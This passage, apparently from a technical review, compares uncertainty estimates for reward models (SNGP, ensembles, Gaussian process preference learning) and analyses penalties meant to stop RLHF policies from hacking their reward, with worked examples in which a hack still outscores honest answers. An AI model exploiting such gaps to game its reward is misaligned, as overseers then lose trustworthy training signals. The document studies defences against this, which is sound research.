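| Calibration error: corrupted CIFAR-100 | 0.258 | 0.060 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| Calibration error: corrupted ImageNet | 0.103 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.050 |

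SNGP was better than the ensemble at detecting images of house numbers, which look nothing like the training photographs. The ensemble was better at the harder task of detecting images from the other CIFAR collection, which contains similar photographs of different things. Researchers call these tasks far and near out-of-distribution detection.

SNGP's calibration was much better than the ensemble's on corrupted CIFAR-100 and about the same on the other two datasets. Part of that advantage may come from tuning, because Liu and colleagues set the overall size of SNGP's variance using held-out data. They note that this works much like temperature scaling, a standard way of making a classifier less confident on every input. An ensemble with the same tuning might close some of the gap. The tuning can't explain the detection results, because multiplying every variance by the same number doesn't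 change their order.

The ensemble remained more accurate. On ImageNet, it correctly classified 77.9 per cent of clean images and 44.9 per cent of corrupted ones, compared with 76.1 and 41.1 per cent for SNGP.

### Combining the two

An ensemble of SNGPs usually did best, which suggests that the two methods complement each other. Liu and colleagues argue that an ensemble adds uncertainty mainly near the boundary between classes, and that a distance-aware output layer adds it far from the data. They recommend combining the methods whenever resources permit, although this gives up SNGP's saving in computation.

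One exception was clean ImageNet images, where ensembling SNGPs raised the calibration error from 0.013 to 0.039. This is probably because averaging the members' probabilities lowers confidence while raising accuracy, so well-calibrated members form an underconfident ensemble. Applying Monte Carlo dropout to an SNGP similarly raised the calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 0.030 to 0.128.

Combining SNGP with ensembling also helped little on a harder problem. Liu and colleagues trained networks to recognise 10 kinds of bacteria from their DNA and tested whether they could detect 60 kinds discovered later. The AUROC was 0.640 for a single network, 0.671 for an ensemble, 0.672 for SNGP and 0.687 for an ensemble of SNGPs. The ensemble of SNGPs therefore still misranked nearly a third of the pairs made up of one DNA sequence from a known kind and one from a new kind.

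### An independent benchmark

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested more than 20 uncertainty methods under a common protocol, and SNGP did badly. The table compares SNGP with a single network, an ensemble of ten and deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), another distance-aware method. DDU also uses spectral normalisation, but instead of using a Gaussian process it measures how dense the training data are around an input in feature space.

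| Test | Single network | SNGP | DDU | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: selective prediction | 0.927 | 0.892 | 0.928 | 0.935 |
| ImageNet: near AUROC | 0.777 | 0.752 | 0.681 | 0.783 |
| ImageNet: far AUROC | 0.779 | 0.767 | 0.798 | 0.820 |
| CIFAR-10: selective prediction | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10: near AUROC | 0.872 | 0.847 | 0.899 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-10: far AUROC | 0.912 | 0.884 | 0.935 | 0.928 |

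SNGP scored below the single network in every row. The near test for CIFAR-10 closely matches a test in the 2022 paper, which also used CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. SNGP scored 0.009 above a single network in that paper but 0.025 below one here. The two studies used different network architectures and uncertainty scores, so this is not an exact replication.

SNGP's settings may partly explain its poor results. Hofman and colleagues also tested each method in active learning, where it chooses its own training examples. On a task with 26 handwritten letters, SNGP's accuracy averaged 24 to 29 per cent over the run, while an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen examples averaged 93 per cent. A poor choice of examples could hardly cause such a large gap, so the SNGP network probably failed to train properly. This suggests that SNGP is sensitive to its settings, which matters to anyone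 considering it for a reward model.

Sampling noise is another possible cause. Hofman and colleagues drew 100 random samples to turn the Gaussian process layer's distribution over scores into class probabilities. In *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) warn that this kind of sampling can be noisy and require a lot of computation, and that reaching a given precision takes more computation as the number of classes grows. They report better uncertainty estimates when they replace sampling with a formula, including for SNGP. But noise is a more plausible explanation for SNGP's loss on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, than for its loss on CIFAR-10, which has ten. SNGP's developers had also found that sampling and a formula gave similar results.

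The choice of uncertainty score had a larger effect. When Hofman and colleagues replaced their usual entropy-based score with one based on whether the samples have the same most likely class, SNGP's AUROC on one of the far ImageNet tests fell from 0.78 to 0.51, which is almost chance, while the ensemble's fell from 0.82 to 0.75. SNGP's samples rarely differ in their most likely class, so this score is zero for most inputs, whether familiar or not.

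DDU's results are a better argument for distance awareness. On CIFAR-10, DDU roughly matched the ensemble while using only one network. On ImageNet, it beat the single-network baseline on far detection but did much worse on near detection. Hofman and colleagues conclude that ensembles of separately trained networks are consistently among the best methods across tasks, and suggest DDU where computation is limited.

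Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) reach a similar view in a literature review published the same year, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. They call ensembles of separately trained networks the gold standard. They also rate three single-network methods as top-tier for out-of-distribution detection: DDU; deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which measures distance to the centre of each class; and deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), which uses a different approximation to a Gaussian process. The benchmark only partly supports this rating, since DUQ scored slightly below the ordinary network on both CIFAR-10 detection tests.

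### Is spectral normalisation needed on pretrained features?

Reward models start from pretrained language models, whose features already separate many kinds of text. If those features preserve distances well enough, a Gaussian process layer might work without spectral normalisation, which would make the method much easier to apply.

The CLINC results suggest that spectral normalisation helps even when the model is already pretrained. Adding it to a BERT model with a Gaussian process layer raised the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969 and cut the calibration error from 0.075 to 0.014. This is one model on one dataset, but it is the case most like a reward model.

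On images, with networks trained from scratch, spectral normalisation had a clear benefit in the 2020 SNGP paper but almost none in the 2022 one. In 2020, it cut the calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 0.175 to 0.090. In 2022, the error was 0.100 without it and 0.099 with it, and the Gaussian process layer alone was slightly better at detecting house numbers (0.964 compared with 0.960). The cause of the change is unclear because one paper computed its predictions by sampling and the other used a formula. In the later results, most of the gain on images came from the output layer.

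Liu and colleagues suggest that better-trained features can partly replace spectral normalisation. They trained networks on altered copies of each image, which should teach a network which differences matter, and expected spectral normalisation to help less as a result. Their CIFAR-100 results don't clearly support this. Spectral normalisation improved the detection of house numbers by 0.011 without the altered copies and by 0.015 with them, and both differences are within the margins of error.

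In the ImageNet part of the independent benchmark, the networks also started from pretrained weights. SNGP lost accuracy on the cases it kept, but DDU, which also uses spectral normalisation, did not. The Gaussian process layer or its settings therefore seem more likely than the normalisation to have caused the loss. The benchmark capped each layer's largest singular value at 6, but the proof that SNGP preserves distances requires a cap of 1 or less. SNGP's developers allow looser caps in practice because other parts of a network also rescale distances, but the guarantee does not hold under those caps.

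### From fixed test sets to a policy that searches

All these tests use a fixed set of inputs that were not selected to fool the uncertainty estimate. Optimisation against a reward model favours the errors that the estimate misses, so even a small miss rate can matter a great deal.

On CLINC, SNGP's AUROC is 0.969 and the ensemble's is 0.964. If uncertainties for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5 per cent of familiar inputs misses about 16 per cent of unfamiliar inputs with SNGP and about 18 per cent with the ensemble. Suppose a policy finds 20 unfamiliar responses that the reward model overrates, and each independently escapes the threshold at these rates. The probability that at least one escapes is 97 per cent with SNGP and 98 per cent with the ensemble. Real misses are not independent, but the example shows why a slightly higher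 AUROC is weak evidence of resistance to search. That resistance depends on whether the misses coincide with the reward model's largest overestimates, which none of these benchmarks measures.

The results also depend on the kind of unfamiliar input. House numbers are a poor model of reward hacking, in which a policy usually starts from ordinary responses and exaggerates some feature of them. Near detection is a closer match, and the ensemble beat SNGP at it in every image comparison above except those in the 2020 paper. But CLINC's unfamiliar requests were also ordinary sentences, and SNGP roughly matched the ensemble on them.

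Selective prediction is less relevant to reward hacking, because many of the errors it measures occur on familiar but ambiguous inputs. Liu and colleagues recommend using distance from the decision boundary to find those errors, and distance from the training data to guard against the worst case when inputs are likely to shift. Reward hacking involves shifting inputs, so SNGP's weak result on selective prediction counts against it less than its weak results on detection do.

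Some of SNGP's difficulties may not carry over to reward models. A reward model returns one number, so its Gaussian process layer gives a variance for the reward directly, without sampling probabilities for 1,000 classes. Model size is a greater concern. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, while many reward models have billions, and a benefit from spectral normalisation in BERT-base may not hold in a much deeper network.

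## How can a Gaussian process layer be fitted to comparisons?

A Gaussian process layer can learn rewards from comparisons much as an ordinary reward model does, but its uncertainty is harder to interpret. The layer estimates a variance for each response's reward. Comparisons provide information only about differences between rewards, so part of that variance is arbitrary. A developer can avoid this problem by measuring the variance of the difference between two rewards, embedding both responses together, or collecting absolute ratings instead of comparisons.

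### The arbitrary constant

Because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant C(x) for each prompt x, two equivalent reward models can appear to disagree. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 1.5 and 0.5, while the other scores them at 11.5 and 10.5. Across the two models, the standard deviation is 5 for each response's score but 0 for the difference between the responses' scores. Xu and colleagues point out that high variance in an ensemble can therefore reflect either real uncertainty or just different but equivalent solutions.

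The harm this does depends on the penalty. If the offset varies independently of the members' other disagreements, it adds the same amount to the variance of every response to a prompt. With a penalty proportional to the variance, the offset therefore lowers all their rewards equally and doesn't change their ranking. It does more harm with a penalty on the standard deviation, because it shrinks the differences between responses. If two responses have variances of 0.25 and 1 without the offset, their standard deviations differ by 0.5. An offset with a variance of 25 reduces that difference to 0.07.

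Eisenstein and colleagues added the term η · (r(x, preferred) + r(x, rejected))² to the loss for their ensembles. This term removes the offset in the first example, leaving both models with scores of 0.5 and −0.5. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and warns that researchers often overlook it. However, the term centres only the pairs in the training data, so offsets can still differ on new prompts. It also pulls a pair of excellent answers and a pair of poor ones towards the same average score, which is a reason to keep η small.

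### Gaussian process preference learning

The statistical groundwork is older than RLHF. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, placed such a distribution over an unobserved quality score f, with the kernel

K(A, B) = exp(−κ‖A − B‖² / 2),

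so that nearby items have similar scores. They assumed that each judgement compares the two scores after adding normal noise with standard deviation s to each, which gives

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 · s)).

Here Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, does the job of the sigmoid in the Bradley–Terry model.

Comparisons combined with this prior have no exact formula for the updated distribution. Chu and Ghahramani used the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable scores and fits a normal distribution with the same curvature at that point. They proved that the search for those scores is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck at a poor local solution. For a new pair, with updated means μ and covariances V, the prediction is

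P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2s² + V_AA + V_BB − 2V_AB)).

The last three terms under the root sum to the variance of the difference between the two scores. The covariance V_AB reduces this variance, because any error that A and B share cancels.

The prior makes the variance of a single score well defined, but comparisons can reduce it only so far. Suppose the scores f(A) and f(B) each have a prior variance of 1 and are uncorrelated because A and B are far apart. Unlimited comparisons between A and B would reduce the variance of f(A) − f(B) to zero but leave the variance of f(A) + f(B) at its prior value of 2, so each score would still have a variance of 0.5.

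The computation needed for an exact calculation also grows with the cube of the number of distinct items. For 100,000 responses, the covariance matrix alone has 10 billion entries. Later work has done more to extend the statistical model than to make it handle larger datasets. For example, *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers judges who cannot tell close options apart and choices that involve several conflicting goals.

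### Scoring each response separately

SNGP makes the calculation affordable by replacing the kernel with D random features. If h is the network's final vector for a prompt and response, the features and reward are

φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b) and r = φᵀβ,

where W and b hold random numbers that stay fixed, and training adjusts only β and the network beneath. Each comparison then becomes an example in a logistic regression whose input is the difference between two feature vectors. The Laplace approximation gives β a normal distribution with covariance Σ, where

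Σ⁻¹ = τI + the sum over comparisons of p(1 − p)(φ₊ − φ₋)(φ₊ − φ₋)ᵀ.

The plus and minus signs mark the preferred and rejected responses, p is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, and τ sets the strength of the prior.

*RewardUQ* gives this formula for a simpler head that uses h itself as the features. The variance of that head depends on the direction and length of h, not on its distance from the training responses. Using random features makes the variance depend on that distance. The experiments in *RewardUQ* also leave out the weight p(1 − p), so adding new comparisons takes less computation. Since the weight never exceeds 0.25, leaving it out counts each comparison as at least four times as much evidence as the full formula would.

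The variance of a difference follows in one step. The difference in reward is (φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀβ, and β has covariance Σ, so

Var[r(y₁) − r(y₂)] = (φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ Σ (φ₁ − φ₂).

Multiplying this out gives the sum of the two rewards' variances minus twice their covariance, as in Chu and Ghahramani's formula, and any constant C(x) drops out. One method in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* by Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) uses a similar quantity to choose which two responses annotators should compare. It picks the pair whose predicted preference varies most across plausible reward models.

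The cancellation can remove too much uncertainty for detecting reward hacking. Suppose the responses A and B from the example above have been compared an unlimited number of times, and we add two hacked responses, H₁ and H₂. The hacked responses are far from all the training data but only 0.3 apart in hidden space, so their rewards have a correlation of 0.96 under the kernel exp(−distance²/2).

| Quantity | Variance |
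|---|---|
| Reward of B alone | 0.50 |
| Reward of H₁ alone | 1.00 |
| Difference between A and B | 0.00 |
| Difference between H₁ and H₂ | 0.09 |
| Difference between H₁ and A | 1.50 |

The low variance for the two hacks is correct, since similar responses probably deserve similar rewards, but it doesn't show whether those rewards should be high or low. Common reinforcement learning algorithms compare several responses drawn from the same policy, so once a policy has drifted into a hacked style, most pairs of its responses will resemble H₁ and H₂.

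The last row of the table suggests a remedy: measure the variance of the reward difference between each response and a trusted reference response to the same prompt. With A as the reference, B has a variance of 0 and H₁ a variance of 1.5, a much clearer separation than the 0.5 and 1 of their single rewards. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result, and it depends on the choice of reference. A developer can easily generate a response from the starting policy for every training prompt and store it as the reference. However, if the reference is unlike the training data, every response to that prompt will look uncertain. If the starting policy already shows the hacked style, the reference will be close to the hacks, and the variance will again fail to reveal them.

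### Embedding both responses together

Xu and colleagues avoid single rewards altogether. Their preference model reads the prompt and both responses as one sequence, takes the final hidden vector at the last token, and passes it to a Gaussian process layer that outputs a preference score g. Unlike a single reward, this score has no arbitrary constant, because enough comparisons would determine the probability of each preference. After training, one more pass through the data computes

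Σ⁻¹ = τI + the sum over comparisons of p(1 − p)φφᵀ,

where φ now describes a whole pair. The uncertainty u and the predicted preference are

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ) and P(first preferred) = σ(g / u),

where λ is a scaling factor. If g = 2, a familiar pair with u close to 1 gets a probability of 88 per cent, while an unfamiliar pair with u = 2 gets 73 per cent. As u grows, the prediction approaches an even split. Liu and colleagues prove that an even split minimises the worst-case loss where the training data provide no information. They note that this is a conservative assumption for ordinary test data, but it is more reasonable when a policy is searching for errors.

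This design avoids the cancellation problem. A pair of responses with similar hacks can lie far from every training pair, so φᵀΣφ can be large even when the two responses are almost identical. This works only if the final vector records what the responses are like. The training loss measures only how well the network predicts which response is better, so the network could discard whatever the two have in common, including a shared hack.

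Reading responses in pairs also has practical drawbacks. A pointwise model needs 8 passes to score 8 responses to a prompt, whereas a preference model needs 28 to compare every pair once. Swapping the two responses should reverse the sign of the score, but the network doesn't guarantee this, so Xu and colleagues train on both orders. The model can also score A above B, B above C and C above A. Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage, since real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, but it means the scores may not correspond to any single reward. To train a policy, they score each response by its average predicted advantage over the others to the same prompt.

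### Learning from absolute ratings

If annotators give each response a mark out of ten, the constant is no longer arbitrary. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for individual responses, such as toxicity or factuality, can form an ensemble without any adjustment. The mathematics is simpler too. If each rating equals φᵀβ plus normal noise with variance s², then for fixed features the distribution of β is exactly normal, with

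Σ⁻¹ = τI + (1/s²) × the sum over responses of φφᵀ.

*Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) adapts SNGP to regression by replacing the Laplace approximation with the exact formula. It also describes how to add new data by updating Σ⁻¹ while leaving the network unchanged. A developer could use the same update to add new labels on a policy's latest outputs.

Xu and colleagues chose comparisons because good ratings are scarcer. Ratings can also bring back the offset in another form, since one annotator's 7 may be another's 5. Combining ratings with comparisons may be a sensible compromise. In the earlier example, comparisons left A and B each with a variance of 0.5, all due to their unknown common level. A single rating of A with a noise variance of 0.5 would halve both variances to 0.25.

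### What spectral normalisation can guarantee

These designs all measure distance between hidden vectors, so they work only if the network maps different responses to vectors that are far apart. Liu and colleagues also require distance in hidden space to correspond to a "suitable" distance between inputs, such as difference in meaning. Spectral normalisation guarantees little of this in a pretrained transformer.

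Capping a weight matrix's largest singular value limits how far a layer can stretch distances, but does not stop the layer from squashing them. Residual connections, which add each block's output to its input, limit the squashing. If two inputs are a distance d apart and the block's contribution differs between them by at most αd, the results stay at least (1 − α)d apart. In the proof that Liu and colleagues rely on, n such blocks multiply distances by a factor between (1 − α)ⁿ and (1 + α)ⁿ. The SNGP example in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) uses a cap of 0.9. With α = 0.9 and 24 blocks, as in BERT-base, distances could shrink by a factor of 10²⁴ or grow by a factor of nearly 5 million. Real networks need not come near these extremes, but the bounds are too loose to guarantee much about how well distances are preserved.

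Attention does not satisfy even this bound. An attention layer replaces each token's vector with an average of vectors from the whole sequence, weighted using dot products between tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that no constant limits how much such a layer can stretch distances. In the simplest case, each token is a single number. A token at 0 gives every token equal weight, and its output changes at a rate that grows with the variance of the tokens. If all the layer's learned weights are 1 and there are a hundred other tokens, half at +10 and half at −10, a small change in the token at 0 changes its output by about 99 times as much. With the others at +100 and −100, the factor is about 9,900. Capping the learned weights at 1 would not reduce these factors, because the weights are already 1.

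Real inputs are finite, so some bound always exists, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the lack of a global bound is not a major limitation in practice. But the size of the bound matters for measuring distance, and Kim and colleagues warn that it can be too large to be useful. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) adds that the bound grows with sequence length, so it is weakest for long responses.

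Kim and colleagues also designed an attention layer that uses distances instead of dot products and has a known bound. In small character-level language models, a version strict enough to meet the condition on residual blocks needed 16 layers to reach a test loss of 1.029, while standard attention reached 1.017 with 8 layers. Pretrained language models use standard attention, so switching to the new layer would probably mean repeating much of the pretraining.

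Other parts of the network also alter distances. Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector to a standard size, so (1, −1) and (10, −10) come out almost the same. Spectral normalisation can also disturb a pretrained model. If a matrix's largest singular value is 10 and the cap is 1, it divides the whole matrix by 10. Fine-tuning then moves responses closer together or further apart according to the preference labels.

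The last step, which reduces the sequence to a single vector, removes whatever guarantee remains. The proof concerns the vectors of all the tokens together, but Xu and colleagues pass only the last token's vector to the Gaussian process layer. If every sequence ends with the same marker, that vector starts out identical for every input, so the residual connections at that position have no initial difference to preserve, and everything that distinguishes two responses has to arrive through attention. The proof therefore does not explain the improvement from spectral normalisation on CLINC.

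Even if the network preserved distances between inputs perfectly, those distances might not match differences in quality. Two proofs that differ by one minus sign are nearly identical as text, yet annotators may accept one and reject the other. A good answer and its French translation may be far apart in hidden space though they are equally good.

### Choosing the layer, length scale and covariance update

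The features usually come from the final layer. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, take them from a frozen language model, so they compute each vector only once. They select examples for labelling partly by how thinly the labelled prompts cover this feature space, which requires no preference labels. Their full method needed 33 and 68 per cent fewer labels than random selection on two summarisation datasets. This suggests that distance between frozen features is informative, though the measure covers only prompts, while hacks appear in responses.

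*RewardUQ* found that small heads did much better on frozen features from a model already fine-tuned as a reward model than on those from a general language model. But that fine-tuning could also make the network discard features that did not affect the training labels. An earlier layer might keep more of these features, but also more irrelevant detail. Whichever layer is used, Σ measures only uncertainty about β, given the features. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that SNGP misses uncertainty between separate solutions that training could have reached, which an ensemble can sample.

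The length scale sets how far apart two responses must be before the model treats them as unrelated. SNGP's standard kernel, exp(−distance²/2), has a length scale of 1, which can be far too short for a large language model. Suppose the final vectors have 4,096 numbers and a length of 64, as they would after layer normalisation without further rescaling. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are then about 9 apart, and the kernel gives them a correlation of about 10⁻¹⁸. The model would then treat almost every new response as completely unfamiliar. With a length scale of 64, the correlation would be 0.99 for these vectors and 0.61 for two with a cosine similarity of 0.5.

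Chu and Ghahramani choose the length scale that makes the observed comparisons most probable. They also describe a kernel with a separate scale for each feature. Separate scales carry a risk for reward hacking, because a feature that made no difference in the training comparisons could get almost no weight, and the variance would then barely rise when a policy exaggerated that feature.

The number of random features also matters, because with a fixed number of them, enough data can make the variance small even for pairs far from the training data. Suppose a preference model has 1,024 features and 100,000 comparisons, spread evenly over all directions in feature space and each with a predicted probability of about 50 per cent. With τ = 1, the variance falls to about 0.04 everywhere, whereas an exact Gaussian process would give 1 for pairs far from the training data.

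Finally, the covariance has to match the finished network. Liu and colleagues describe a moving average that updates Σ⁻¹ after each batch, but they note that a single pass through the data in the final epoch is enough. The moving average settles near the total for one batch, so the variance depends on the batch size instead of the amount of data. An exact sum avoids this if the developer resets it at the start of each epoch, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* recommends. Without the reset, three epochs would count every comparison three times, partly with features that the network no longer produces. Xu and colleagues avoid both problems by computing Σ in a separate pass after training, but Σ would have to be recomputed after any further fine-tuning of the network.

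## How should uncertainty change the reward that the policy optimises?

Suppose a reward model scores one response 2.01 and another 2.00, but has far less evidence for the first score. Ordinary RLHF still favours the first response, because it treats the estimates as exact. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses a similar example to argue that RLHF lacks pessimism. The usual remedy is to penalise uncertainty. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives the general form of the penalised reward as r − λs, where r is the estimated reward, s measures its uncertainty and λ sets the degree of caution. This form does not specify which measure of uncertainty to use or how large to make λ.

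### Deriving the penalty

Hahami and colleagues derive both from one principle. They replace the single score with a distribution p over the rewards that a response might deserve. An imagined adversary may swap p for any other distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between them. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

r̃ = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

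To solve this, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and let Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / Z, which is p with its probability shifted towards low rewards. Substituting these turns the total into β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log Z. The first term is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*, so

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The result never exceeds the mean reward, and the usual rules for combining an ensemble's scores follow from it:

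- As β grows, changing p becomes too costly for the adversary, and r̃ approaches the mean.
- As β shrinks towards zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, and r̃ approaches the minimum.
- In between, r̃ = μ − σ²/2β + κ₃/6β² − …, where κ₃ measures skew. Stopping after the second term gives the variance penalty, with λ = 1/2β.

If p is a normal distribution, all the later terms are zero and μ − σ²/2β is exact. SNGP's Laplace approximation produces a normal distribution, so the formula suits SNGP well, but it can be a poor approximation for a small ensemble. The table shows the results of both versions for response B from the earlier comparison of rules, with its five scores (6.0, 1.5, 1.0, 2.5 and 1.5) treated as equally likely.

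| β | Exact formula | Mean − variance/2β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | −14.00 |

No member scored B below 1.0, so a reward of −14 is hard to defend. A very high score increases the variance as much as a very low one, whereas high scores barely affect the exact formula when β is small. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles, because the exact one can depend heavily on a single low score. But they also note that with five members, the variance estimate itself has a relative error of about 71 per cent.

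### One coefficient or two?

The coefficient on the uncertainty penalty can differ from β, the coefficient that controls how strongly the policy is discouraged from moving away from the starting policy. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use β for both, but they mention that a developer could use a multiple, cβ, for the uncertainty penalty.

Tying λ to β removes the need to retune λ whenever the scale of the rewards changes. If the rewards and β both double, the uncertainty penalty doubles too, and the optimal policy stays the same. However, a developer can no longer adjust β and the uncertainty penalty separately. Halving β to let the policy move further also doubles the penalty.

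Tying λ to β also makes calibration more important. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may have been compensating for variances that were too large or too small. A λ fixed at 1/2β can't do this so, for example, the shortcut of leaving p(1 − p) out of SNGP's covariance formula would shrink the penalty along with the variance. Even a tuned λ corrects only the overall size of the variances, so it can't help if the variance is low on the responses that the reward model overrates.

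Hahami and colleagues suggest improving calibration by training on annotators' stated confidence with the Brier score, the squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome. Their paper is purely theoretical, so they don't test whether this or the penalty works in training.

Probability theory does not require pessimism either. A second derivation in the same paper averages over the possible rewards without an adversary and gives +β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which raises the reward of uncertain responses. The argument for the pessimistic version is that optimisation favours responses whose rewards are overestimated.

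### A worked example

Suppose five reward models have all learned that more detail makes an answer better. True quality rises with detail until it reaches 1 and then stays there, but the models' scores keep rising, with slopes of 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and 1.1. At a detail level of 4, their mean score is 4 with a standard deviation of 0.28, so the mean overestimates true quality by 3.

A distance-aware estimator could have the same mean scores as this ensemble but a variance of 0.09 at level 1 and 1 at level 4.

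| Penalised score | Detail level 1 | Detail level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble: mean − standard deviation | 0.93 | 3.72 |
| Distance-aware: mean − variance/2β, β = 0.1 | 0.55 | −1.00 |
| Distance-aware: mean − variance/2β, β = 0.5 | 0.91 | 3.00 |

The ensemble's penalty hardly affects the hack, as in the earlier example of ever-longer summaries. Even the ensemble's minimum keeps rising, by 0.9 for each extra unit of detail. The distance-aware penalty defeats the hack when β = 0.1 but not when β = 0.5. In general, the hack loses only if

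β < (difference in variance) / (2 × difference in mean),

which here is 0.91/6, or about 0.15. Distance awareness is therefore not enough by itself. The variance has to rise far enough to offset the overestimate.

This is also a reason to use separate coefficients for the KL term and the uncertainty penalty. With β = 0.5 for both, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the hack relative to the honest answer by about 65, compared with 403 without the uncertainty penalty. If the developer keeps 0.5 for the KL term but uses 0.1 for the uncertainty penalty, the factor falls to 0.045.

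### When the variance levels off

Far from the training data, a Gaussian process's variance levels off at the prior variance, the value it had before training. Xu and colleagues approximate the process with cosines of fixed amplitude, and it follows from their formulas that the approximate variance is also bounded, however far a pair of responses lies from the training data.

Suppose the variance of 1 in the example is the maximum. With β = 0.1, the penalty can never exceed 5. At a detail level of 8, the mean is 8 and the penalised score is 3, so the hack again beats the honest answer, as it does at any detail level above 5.55. Reinforcement learning that moves in small steps might not get past the low scores in between, but best-of-n sampling could select such an answer if the starting policy ever wrote one. Once the variance is flat, the penalised reward rises as steeply as the original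 one, so the penalty no longer pushes the policy back.

The penalty also cancels out when all the responses to a prompt have the maximum variance, because subtracting the same amount from each leaves the differences between them unchanged. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a similar problem in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, a subtracted penalty enters the loss only as the difference between the two responses' uncertainties. They prefer to multiply each reward by exp(−u/τ), where u is the uncertainty and τ a constant, so that equal uncertainties still reduce the gap between the two rewards.

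*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested another capped penalty, though not a distance-aware one. Its network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each reward. It measures uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how much this distribution overlaps with those of up to 10,000 earlier responses, so with λ = 10 the penalty can't exceed 10. A second reward model, trained on a separate half of the preference data, scored the policy. These scores began to fall after about 3,000 training steps, compared with about 1,500 when the policy was trained with an ordinary reward model. An ensemble of five delayed the fall only slightly. With λ = 100, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

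The penalty thus delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. This may be partly because the penalty was based on overlap, which shrinks as a response's mean reward moves away from the others. Two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 overlap completely if their means are equal, but by only 0.14 if the means are 4 apart. A response with an unusually high score can therefore get a smaller penalty, when it should get a larger one to guard against hacking.

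### What the mean does far from the data

In the worked example, the mean score kept rising, as it might if a developer took the mean from an ordinary reward model and only the variance from a Gaussian process. The mean of an exact Gaussian process instead returns to the prior mean, usually zero, far from the data, because nothing in the training set is correlated with the new response. An approximation with random features does this only roughly. The return to the prior mean could prevent runaway scores without any penalty, but only if good familiar responses score above that mean.

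Training on comparisons leaves the prior mean near the middle of the training responses' rewards. When the model learns from a comparison between two unrelated responses, it raises one reward and lowers the other by the same amount, so their average stays at the prior mean. An unfamiliar response therefore gets about the same reward as an average training response. If the prior mean is 0 and a policy's usual answers score 2, the policy gains nothing by switching to unfamiliar ones. But on a hard prompt where its usual answers score −1, an unfamiliar answer would raise its reward by 1.

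Lowering the prior mean doesn't solve this, because it lowers the familiar rewards by the same amount. Adding some absolute ratings would help, because they can place familiar responses above the prior. A variance penalty would also help, by lowering the unfamiliar response's score below 0.

### Shrinking scores instead of subtracting

Xu and colleagues divide a preference score by its uncertainty u, which can weaken a preference but never reverse it. If the reward model scores a hack above an honest answer, a policy trained on the divided score would still learn the hack, but more slowly.

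Some algorithms would undo even this slowdown. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response. If every comparison in a group has the same u, dividing by the standard deviation cancels it.

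Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by 1 + λ × uncertainty. Singha sees an advantage in keeping positive values positive, because subtracting a large penalty and clipping the result at zero can leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Exponential shrinkage also avoids negative values, but its gradient fades faster as uncertainty grows.

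Dividing a positive reward by an uncertainty term keeps it positive, which can be a weakness against reward hacking. In the worked example, the standard deviations are 1 for the hack and 0.3 for the honest answer, so the discounted scores are 4/(1 + λ) and 1/(1 + 0.3λ). The hack scores higher for every value of λ. Division also makes uncertain responses with negative rewards look better, since dividing −4 by 2 gives −2. Rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so the ranking would depend on an arbitrary constant added to the rewards. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by using a preference model, in which zero always means that neither response is better.

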